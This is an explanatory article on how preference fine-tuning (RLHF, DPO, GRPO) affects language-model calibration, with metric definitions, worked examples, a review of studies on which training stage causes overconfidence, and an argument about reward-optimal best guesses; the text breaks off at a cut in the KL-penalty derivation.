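# What makes language models overconfident after preference fine-tuning: rater instructions, reward models, optimiser settings, and how to test them

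## What is calibration, and how does preference fine-tuning work?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibration also applies to language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and write by drawing tokens from those probabilities. A model that gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence is well calibrated if about eighty are correct and overconfident if only sixty are.

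Developers pretrain a chat model to predict text and later fine-tune it on human preferences, so that it learns to write the responses people prefer. The best-known method for this fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Pretrained models are often fairly well calibrated, but preference fine-tuning tends to make their calibration worse, as OpenAI documented in its GPT-4 technical report. Later releases are harder to check. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. The missing results matter because people tend to act on answers that sound sure without double-checking them as they would hesitant ones.

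### Measuring calibration

The standard measures need two inputs for each answer $i$: a confidence $\hat{p}_i$ between 0 and 1, and a label $y_i$ that equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, calibration is perfect when

$$P(y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

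Researchers cannot check this condition directly on a finite set of answers, because hardly any two answers have exactly the same confidence. They therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin $B_m$, they compute the share of correct answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The plot does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only three answers.

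Two numbers condense the plot, the calibration gap and the expected calibration error (ECE). For $N$ answers in $M$ bins,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i), \qquad \text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

A positive gap means overconfidence. Because the gap is signed, overconfidence in one bin can cancel out underconfidence in another. ECE avoids this, but it doesn't show the direction of the error, and its value depends somewhat on how the researcher chooses the bins.

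The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{AUROC} = P(\hat{p}^{+} > \hat{p}^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat{p}^{+} = \hat{p}^{-}).$$

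An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five of them at 0.9 confidence and five at 0.3.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Mean confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is 0.5, so the gap is +0.10. ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, twice the gap, because it uses the absolute gap in each bin, so the underconfident bin doesn't offset the overconfident one. AUROC compares each of the five correct answers with each of the five wrong ones, giving 25 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs (three correct answers at 0.9 against three wrong ones at 0.3), and 12 pairs tie. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. The Brier score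 is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09)/10 = 0.29.

Suppose the model then learns one more fact, so that four of the five answers at 0.9 are correct, while its confidence in every answer stays the same. Accuracy rises to 0.6, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy falls to zero, and ECE drops to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. ECE has halved even though the model's confidence has not changed. Fine-tuning often changes accuracy, so ECE alone, measured before and after training, does not show whether confidence, accuracy or both changed. Studies also need to report mean confidence and accuracy separately.

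ECE also doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that gives 0.5 to all ten of the original answers has an ECE of 0, since half of them are correct. A model that gives 0.6 to the first group and 0.4 to the second also has an ECE of 0, but its confidence is more informative. The Brier score reflects the difference (0.25 against 0.24), and so does AUROC (0.5 against 0.6). But AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so it can miss overconfidence. Raising the original 0.9 to 0.99 and the 0.3 to 0.6 leaves AUROC at 0.60, while the gap between mean confidence and accuracy nearly triples.

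### What counts as a model's confidence

These formulas need a confidence number, and there are several ways to get one from a language model. Answer-token confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this may be the probability of a single letter. For a longer answer, it is the product of the token probabilities. That product shrinks with length, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Sampling confidence comes from asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree in meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) covers one common way to group answers, in which a separate model judges whether two answers imply each other.

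Stated confidence is a number or phrase in the model's output that expresses a level of confidence in its answer. Hedging in prose ("I think", "it may have been", a refusal to answer) also conveys doubt but gives no number, so someone has to decide how much doubt each expresses before applying any formula.

How often a model gives an answer, how often it is right, and how confident it says it is need not match. A model could answer "Canberra" in 90% of samples, be right on 90% of such questions, and still add "I am 100% sure" every time. One reason to expect such mismatches is that the pretraining loss acts directly on the probability of "Canberra", whereas a sentence about confidence is just more text to predict. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from such text how people talk about being sure, but little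 about how often they are right.

A model's token probabilities can be better or worse calibrated than the confidence it states. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found pretrained models remarkably well calibrated in sampling confidence, but cautions that other kinds of confidence may behave differently. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the small open model Gemma-3-4B answered 15.7% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.497 for token confidence and 0.783 for stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes from earlier experiments that, after RLHF, asking a model for a number can give better calibration than reading its token probabilities.

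Part of the disagreement may come from how confidence is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open instruction-tuned models on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. After a bare question, token confidence averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. After the prompt that had produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. The AUROC of token confidence also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with a constant 0.702 for stated confidence. The prompt therefore changed how the answers ranked by token confidence, as well as the confidence values themselves.

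This complicates comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Kim and Kang found the shift weaker in the pretrained versions of the same models, which suggests that even an identical prompt may affect the two versions differently.

### From text prediction to preference training

During pretraining the model receives a penalty of $-\log p$ for each token of real text, where $p$ is the probability it had given that token. This log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule: as *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines the term, the expected score has its single best value when the reported probability is the true one. To see why, suppose "yes" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time. A model that assigns $p$ to "yes" pays on average

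$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $p = 0.7$. At that value the model pays 0.61 (in natural logarithms). At $p = 0.9$ it pays 0.76, because the 30% of cases in which it was nearly sure and wrong cost more than it saves on the rest. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that gets each of these right also gets the passage right, as *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out.

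The guarantee holds for expected loss, but a network that sees the same examples many times can keep lowering its training loss by assigning higher probabilities to answers it has memorised. Guo and colleagues observed this in an image classifier, whose log loss on test images got worse late in training while its error rate improved from 29% to 27%. This is probably less of a problem in pretraining, because the text is so plentiful and varied. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured an ECE below 0.1 on next-token prediction for all eight models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

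Log loss also rewards the model for matching its training text, which is often wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers about the subject. Fine-tuning is meant to select the correct answer from what the model has learned.

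Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the classic procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses, and trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate these responses on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same log loss as pretraining. The loss on held-out examples worsened after the first pass over this small dataset, but the team made 16 passes because human ratings kept improving. A model might therefore lose some calibration during SFT, before it is trained on any preference data.

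Next the contractors, following written instructions, ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained a reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference in scores into a probability that raters prefer the winner $y_w$ to the loser $y_l$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

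$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad L_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A difference of 1 predicts that raters pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. This is log loss again, and so it favours honest probabilities, but the event in question is now a rater's choice. A reward model could forecast those choices perfectly and still give high scores to confident errors, if confident errors are what raters like.

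In the last stage the model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to raise the score. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

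Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, which writes the responses $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL term grows as the two models' output distributions diverge, and a smaller coefficient $\beta$ allows training to move the model further from the reference. No part of this objective compares the model's probability for an answer with how often such answers are correct. The reward model's only input is the text, so a response gets the same reward whether the model in training gave it a probability of 60% or 95%.

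The objective has an exact optimum, which multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises them, but in practice the optimiser approaches it in small steps. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch of responses was fresh, and let $A_t$ be the advantage, an estimate of how much better things went than expected. PPO maximises

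$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a well-rewarded token has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further gains nothing until the next batch. The clip limits how far the model moves in each step, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from its starting point overall. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected reward used to compute $A_t$. Users of PPO also choose how many passes to make over each batch and whether to add a bonus for varied output. Schulman and colleagues tested their settings on simulated robots and Atari games, so their results provide no evidence about how the popular $\varepsilon = 0.2$ affects the calibration of language models.

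Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and fits the language model straight to the preference pairs, with $\beta\,s(x,y)$ standing in for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss, where $s(x,y) = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of a response:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

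Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective, but it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so the model gets no feedback on its current outputs.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value function, and instead draws a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

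$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)\right], \quad A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

It also moves the KL penalty out of the reward, where PPO pipelines usually put it, and into the loss.

All of these methods can narrow the range of things a model is likely to write. Entropy measures that range. For a next-token distribution $p$, it is $H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one token is certain. Four options at 25% each have an entropy of 2 bits, while a split of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% has about 0.24 bits. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a large fall in entropy during training that leaves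 the probability concentrated on a few tokens. Some fall is healthy, since a model that has learned the answer should put more probability on it. *Long-MDR* (2026), a project that trains research agents, diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped improving. Entropy alone cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because measuring calibration also requires knowing which answers are correct.

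### Where overconfidence could enter

Overconfidence can first enter through the raters' comparisons. If the instructions favour clear and decisive answers, or if raters cannot check the facts and judge by tone, they will tend to prefer confident text, and every later stage will inherit that preference. Whoever writes the instructions has to choose what raters should prioritise. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluation.

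A second possible cause of overconfidence is error in the reward model, which might score confident-sounding responses higher than the raters did. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of raters whose data they had not seen. The training raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so much of the reward models' shortfall probably reflects disagreement among people. We cannot tell from accuracy alone whether the reward models' errors favour confident responses.

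The third possible cause is the optimiser. Even with careful raters and an accurate reward model, a small $\beta$ or too many passes over each batch could concentrate probability on a few responses. Under DPO, this effect is hard to separate from reward error because the same weights define both the policy and the reward. A study that replaces PPO with DPO changes both the reward modelling and the optimisation.

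The possible causes of overconfidence may affect different kinds of confidence. Raters see only words, so their preferences most directly affect stated confidence and hedging, while $\beta$ and the clipping range act on token probabilities. A study that measures only one of these kinds of confidence could wrongly rule out a cause that affects the other.

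## Does preference fine-tuning damage calibration, and at which stage?

A chat model goes through several rounds of training after pretraining, and any of them could damage its calibration. Most comparisons find that chat models are worse calibrated than the pretrained models they were built from, at least in the probability they assign to an answer letter. Few studies separate the effects of each round, and their results conflict. One attributes the damage to SFT and another to DPO, but they used different training data and measured different kinds of confidence.

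### The GPT-4 plots

The best-known evidence is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects, and recorded the probabilities each version assigned to A, B, C and D. The pretrained version's curve lay almost on the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training (everything that follows pretraining), ECE was 0.074.

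These values are hard to compare with most others in the literature, because the plots include all four options for each question, while most studies count only the model's preferred answer. One option in four is correct and the four probabilities add up to about 1, so mean accuracy and mean confidence are both about 0.25 whatever the model does, and the calibration gap is about zero in both plots. Overconfidence appears as a curve that is too flat, because options with high probabilities are right less often than those probabilities imply and options with low probabilities are right more often.

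GPT-4's loss of calibration was probably larger than 0.074 suggests if measured the more common way, which calculates expected calibration error (ECE) on the model's top answer only. Averaging over all four options can make the error look smaller. Suppose a model always puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others, and its top answer is right 85% of the time. ECE on the top answer is 0.12. The other three options are each right 5% of the time, so ECE over all four is 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.06.

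A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the rise. OpenAI also ran both versions on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams, and their average scores were equal. Post-training seems to have changed how GPT-4 spread its probabilities much more than which answers it got right.

OpenAI disclosed too little to show whether the damage came from SFT, the reward or the optimiser. It confirmed that post-training used RLHF, with GPT-4 classifiers supplying an extra reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and it mentioned additional SFT data. It withheld the model's size, the datasets and the rest of the training method, and it showed no calibration plot for any version between the pre-trained and post-trained models.

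The difference in calibration between two models can be much larger than the change post-training caused in GPT-4. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor GPT-3.5 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of any stage of training.

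### Damage during supervised fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues could examine the stages separately because they did the fine-tuning themselves. They ran SFT on LLaMA-7B, an open pretrained model, using two datasets cut to the same size: Alpaca, generated by an OpenAI model, and OpenAssistant, written by volunteers. After each of three passes over the data, they measured token confidence on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages and MMLU questions.

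Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generally made calibration worse, and in almost every run calibration worsened with more passes over the training data. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca did the most harm. One pass over OpenAssistant left the model better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA was before fine-tuning, perhaps because it had learned to follow the question format, but later passes undid the gain. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so most of the change was in confidence.

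In pretraining, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that longer training tended to improve calibration. Both stages use log loss, so the loss alone can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that a model can memorise a small dataset that it sees three times, as the image classifier in the previous section did. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the variety of the data matters too. Alpaca was generated from only 175 human-written seed tasks, and its responses are more similar in meaning to one another than those in OpenAssistant are. They say this suspicion is mostly intuition, and they did not test the effect of variety on its own.

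The team then ran PPO on the Alpaca-trained model for three epochs and found no significant further rise in ECE. This is weaker evidence that PPO is harmless than it first appears, because PPO had much less freedom to change the model than full fine-tuning did. To save computing power, the team ran it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains only a small correction. In place of a full update to a weight matrix $W$, LoRA learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

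$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $r$ is the width of the thin matrices and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the team's setting of $r = 16$ leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million, less than 1%. Zhu and colleagues had themselves found that calibration holds up better during SFT with LoRA. It became visibly worse from pass to pass with full fine-tuning, while the change with LoRA was often around 0.001. PPO's good result could therefore come from LoRA.

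PPO also started from a model whose calibration SFT had already damaged. If that model was assigning probabilities close to 1 to its answers, PPO could not have made it much more overconfident, even if the same PPO run would have made a well-calibrated model overconfident. Zhu and colleagues therefore conclude only that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already been through instruction tuning (their name for SFT).

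Two more details limit how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF. The published settings don't list a KL coefficient, and the paper doesn't report how much PPO raised the reward, so PPO may have barely changed the model. GPT-4, not people, ranked the responses used to train the reward model, so the experiment can't show what effect human raters' preferences would have had.

### Damage during DPO

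*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* points to the preference stage instead. It compares three public models from one lineage: the pretrained Mistral-7B, a version after SFT, and a version after both SFT and DPO. It measures sampling confidence from 50 answers to each question and checks whether the most common answer is correct. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

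The same researchers ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the pretrained models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the finished chat models were not, and most of the poorly calibrated ones were overconfident.

They explain the pattern with an argument about log loss. Take a group of questions on which the model gives its most common answer a probability of $q = 0.7$ but is right only a share $a = 0.6$ of the time. Now multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1 again. The average log loss changes by

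$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\big(1 - q + q e^{\tau}\big) - a\tau, \qquad \Delta L'(0) = q - a.$$

The slope at $\tau = 0$ equals the calibration gap. Since $q$ is larger than $a$, a slightly negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. The best $\tau$ lowers the model's probability to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question, using natural logarithms. Some value of $\tau$ lowers the loss unless $q = a$. The paper proves more generally that a model's sampling confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind, at any confidence level, can reduce its log loss.

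To apply this theorem to real models, the researchers assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. This improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it generates the first word, how likely it is to reach a given answer. Otherwise it has no basis for determining which first words to make less likely. To test this, they trained small LoRA add-ons to predict a model's own distribution of answers from the question alone, using Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Models whose answer distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

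Nothing in the DPO loss pulls $q$ back towards $a$ in this way. This removes the theoretical reason to expect calibration to survive DPO, but it doesn't imply that DPO must ruin it.

The theory applies only to questions like the ones in the training data, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that SFT, which uses log loss, damaged calibration. A model that minimises its loss on Alpaca may still be poorly calibrated on Wikipedia text or MMLU. The two teams also studied different kinds of confidence, and they might have agreed if they had tested the same models in the same way.

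The comparison of the three Mistral models covers only one lineage. The DPO stage also introduced new data along with a new loss, so the preference pairs themselves might have caused the change in calibration. A result for DPO also may not hold for PPO, which trains on responses the model has just written.

### An experiment on a model that had already had reinforcement learning

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared SFT, GRPO and DPO directly. All three runs started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used the same training data, covering seven benchmark tasks, for 1,600 steps. On four classification benchmarks, confidence was the probability of the model's chosen label divided by the total probability of all the allowed labels. On the maths and trivia benchmarks, the team asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

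$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the results were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, yet ECE fell after both. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, and their figures for the four classification benchmarks support this. Average accuracy on those benchmarks rose from 82.0% to 85.5% with GRPO and to 87.5% with DPO. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives 0.984 at the start and 0.994 after either method. By this estimate, confidence started near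 its maximum and rose by about one percentage point, while accuracy rose by several. The only clear evidence of harm is the fall in AUROC after DPO, and AUROC measures ranking, not calibration.

The starting model's confidence was also polarised. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered 54% correctly without supporting documents. Its confidence was at least 0.9 on 69% of the questions, below 0.1 on 25%, and in between on about 6%. After SFT, more than 80% fell in between. Xie and colleagues found a similar polarisation in other released models and attribute it to reinforcement learning. But they had no version of Qwen from before reinforcement learning to compare, so their experiment doesn't show when the polarisation arose. Adjusting the temperature might also remove part of it, since *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues,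 2022) found that this largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF model.

The good result for SFT needs similar caution because the training was unusual. Its data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included versions in which the model judged its own answers, so the team used log loss to train the model on the same kind of forecasts they later graded. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, trained on general instructions and tested on something else. The result therefore shows that SFT can restore calibration when the data contain the right labels, but not that the SFT stage of a normal chat model is harmless. The benchmarks also have known answers, so none of the three runs tests the effect of human preferences.

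### When the metric decides the answer

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared pretrained and fine-tuned versions of seven open models, including Llama, Mistral and Gemma, on multiple-choice benchmarks. In several cases, calibration as measured by ECE improved after fine-tuning. Examples include OLMo-7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, and Llama-3-8B on the humanities part of MMLU.

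They then switched to static calibration error (SCE), which checks the probability of every option and not only the favourite. For $K$ options and $N$ questions,

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_{m,k}) - \text{conf}(B_{m,k})\big|,$$

where $B_{m,k}$ holds the questions on which the probability of option $k$ falls in bin $m$, and accuracy is the share of them on which $k$ is correct. Suppose a model gives its favourite 80% and is right 80% of the time. It puts the remaining 20% on a single rival, though the other three options are in fact equally likely to be correct. Its ECE is 0, but its SCE is about 0.07 if each letter takes each role equally often. A model can therefore become worse calibrated across the options while its favourite answer looks fine.

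By this measure, calibration got worse or hardly changed in the cases where ECE had improved. The results still depended on how Oh and Hwang measured confidence. When they scored each option by its least likely token, SCE fell by 1% to 6% for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on two benchmarks. When they used the probability of the option's letter, SCE rose for every model on every task. They conclude that, under strict conditions, fine-tuning consistently harms calibration.

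That conclusion may be right, and the GPT-4 plots, which also cover all four options, are consistent with it. But Oh and Hwang chose to focus on SCE after seeing that it rose more consistently than ECE, which makes a uniform result more likely. A study that fixed its measure in advance would be more convincing. They also report changes as percentages, so a model that started with a tiny error can show a huge increase.

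Of the seven models Oh and Hwang compared, OLMo-7B had the largest relative increase on every task and Qwen2-72B the smallest, and the order of the others changed little between tasks. Oh and Hwang attribute this stable ranking to differences in the data and algorithms that each developer used for fine-tuning. It could also reflect how well calibrated each model was before fine-tuning, or its size, since Qwen2-72B was the largest. They compared only the pretrained and finished versions of each model, so their results can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training.

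### Effects of the prompt and the answer format

Some of the difference in calibration between pretrained and chat models may come from how they are prompted rather than from damage done by fine-tuning. Researchers usually give a pretrained model plain text, often with a few worked examples, and give a chat model a conversation with labelled turns. Kim and Kang's experiment, described in the previous section, showed that the text before an answer can greatly change the answer's token probability for the same model and answer.

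*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chat models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. A pretrained model has no assistant turn, so a study might place the answer in the assistant's turn for the chat model and in plain text for the pretrained one. The chat model's extra confidence would then look like an effect of training. Presenting answers as the model's own could also have influenced the self-assessments that Xie and colleagues collected, since they asked each model about an answer it had just given.

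Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, creates a similar problem. On hard problems the model can't predict its answer in advance, so the argument for calibration in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* no longer applies. Pretrained models were well calibrated on maths when they answered at once, but underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but many samples gave other answers, so sampling confidence was far below accuracy. Chat models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on a set made up mostly of competition-level problems. Researchers should therefore hold the style of answer fixed, or they will attribute to training a change that comes from the reasoning.

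In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) argued that a chat model can still give useful confidence estimates after RLHF if the user asks for them in words or numbers and ignores the token probabilities. They worked mainly with closed models, whose earlier versions outsiders could not test. Their result therefore compares stated confidence with token probabilities in finished models, and doesn't show whether stated confidence got better or worse during training. Later experiments, covered in the discussion of reward models, found that RLHF makes models more overconfident when they state their confidence.

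The evidence is fairly strong that post-training as a whole can harm calibration. It is much weaker on how much of the harm comes from SFT and how much from preference training, because none of these studies tracks both token and sampling confidence in a single model through pretraining, SFT and a full PPO run.

| Study | Stages compared | Kind of confidence | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
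| OpenAI | Pretrained and post-trained GPT-4 | Answer-token, all four options | ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074 | Undisclosed training, with no version in between |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, then SFT, then PPO | Answer-token and next-token | SFT did the damage; PPO added almost none | PPO used LoRA and started from a miscalibrated model |
| *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* | Mistral-7B, then SFT, then DPO | Sampling | The DPO model was the worst calibrated | One lineage; new data and a new loss arrived together |
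| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then SFT, GRPO or DPO separately | Answer-token and the model's yes/no judgement of its answer | ECE fell sharply after SFT and slightly after GRPO and DPO | The starting model had already had reinforcement learning; SFT practised the tested tasks |
| Oh and Hwang | Seven pretrained models and their fine-tuned versions | Answer-token, read in three ways | ECE sometimes fell; SCE on answer letters always rose | All fine-tuning stages combined; measure chosen after seeing results |
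| Tian and colleagues | Finished chat models only | Stated, against token probabilities | Stated confidence can remain useful after RLHF | No comparison with earlier stages |

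## Would accurate rewards and an exact optimiser still produce overconfidence?

The fine-tuned model's answer probabilities can be overconfident even if the raters never err, the reward model predicts their judgements exactly, and the optimiser finds the true maximum of its objective. This is because the objective rewards good answers regardless of the probability the model gave them. Real reward models are noisy and biased, but the ideal case shows how much miscalibration to expect without errors from the raters, reward model or optimiser.

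### Why a model might always give its best guess

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, made this argument in 2023 in an online discussion of the GPT-4 calibration plots. If a model thinks there is an 80% chance that the answer is A and a 20% chance that it is B, users generally want it to say A, or better still "probably A". They don't want A in 80% of its replies and B in the rest. If the model says A with probability $p$, its expected accuracy is

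$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

If a model gives A an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance, choosing between them in those proportions gives 68% accuracy, while always saying A gives 80%. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes $p$, the probability that the model says A, towards 1. Before fine-tuning, $p$ was also an estimate of how likely A was to be the answer, but afterwards it is only the chance that the model will say A. Christiano thought one would expect the same from a person trying to be helpful. If he is right, a poor reliability diagram for answer tokens doesn't show that the model has lost its information about how likely each answer is to be correct.

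Another participant replied that if RLHF amounted to a proper scoring rule on factual questions, the model's probability of saying A would match its belief in A, given enough varied training data. This is correct, but an ordinary reward isn't a proper scoring rule for token probabilities. Suppose the model believes A with probability 0.8 and says A with probability $p$. Under the log score, its average score would be $0.8\log p + 0.2\log(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.8$. A reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so the expected reward is linear in $p$ and is highest at 0 or 1 unless the two answers tie. The participant also conceded that the gap between what the model says and what it believes may do little harm, since users might recover calibrated probabilities by asking for them.

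A third commenter pointed out that Christiano's argument didn't explain why the GPT-4 plot after RLHF looked much better between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%. Taken literally, the argument implies that the model would give almost no probabilities in either range. Something must keep the model from always giving its best guess, and the obvious candidate is the KL penalty.

### The exact optimum with a KL penalty

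For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

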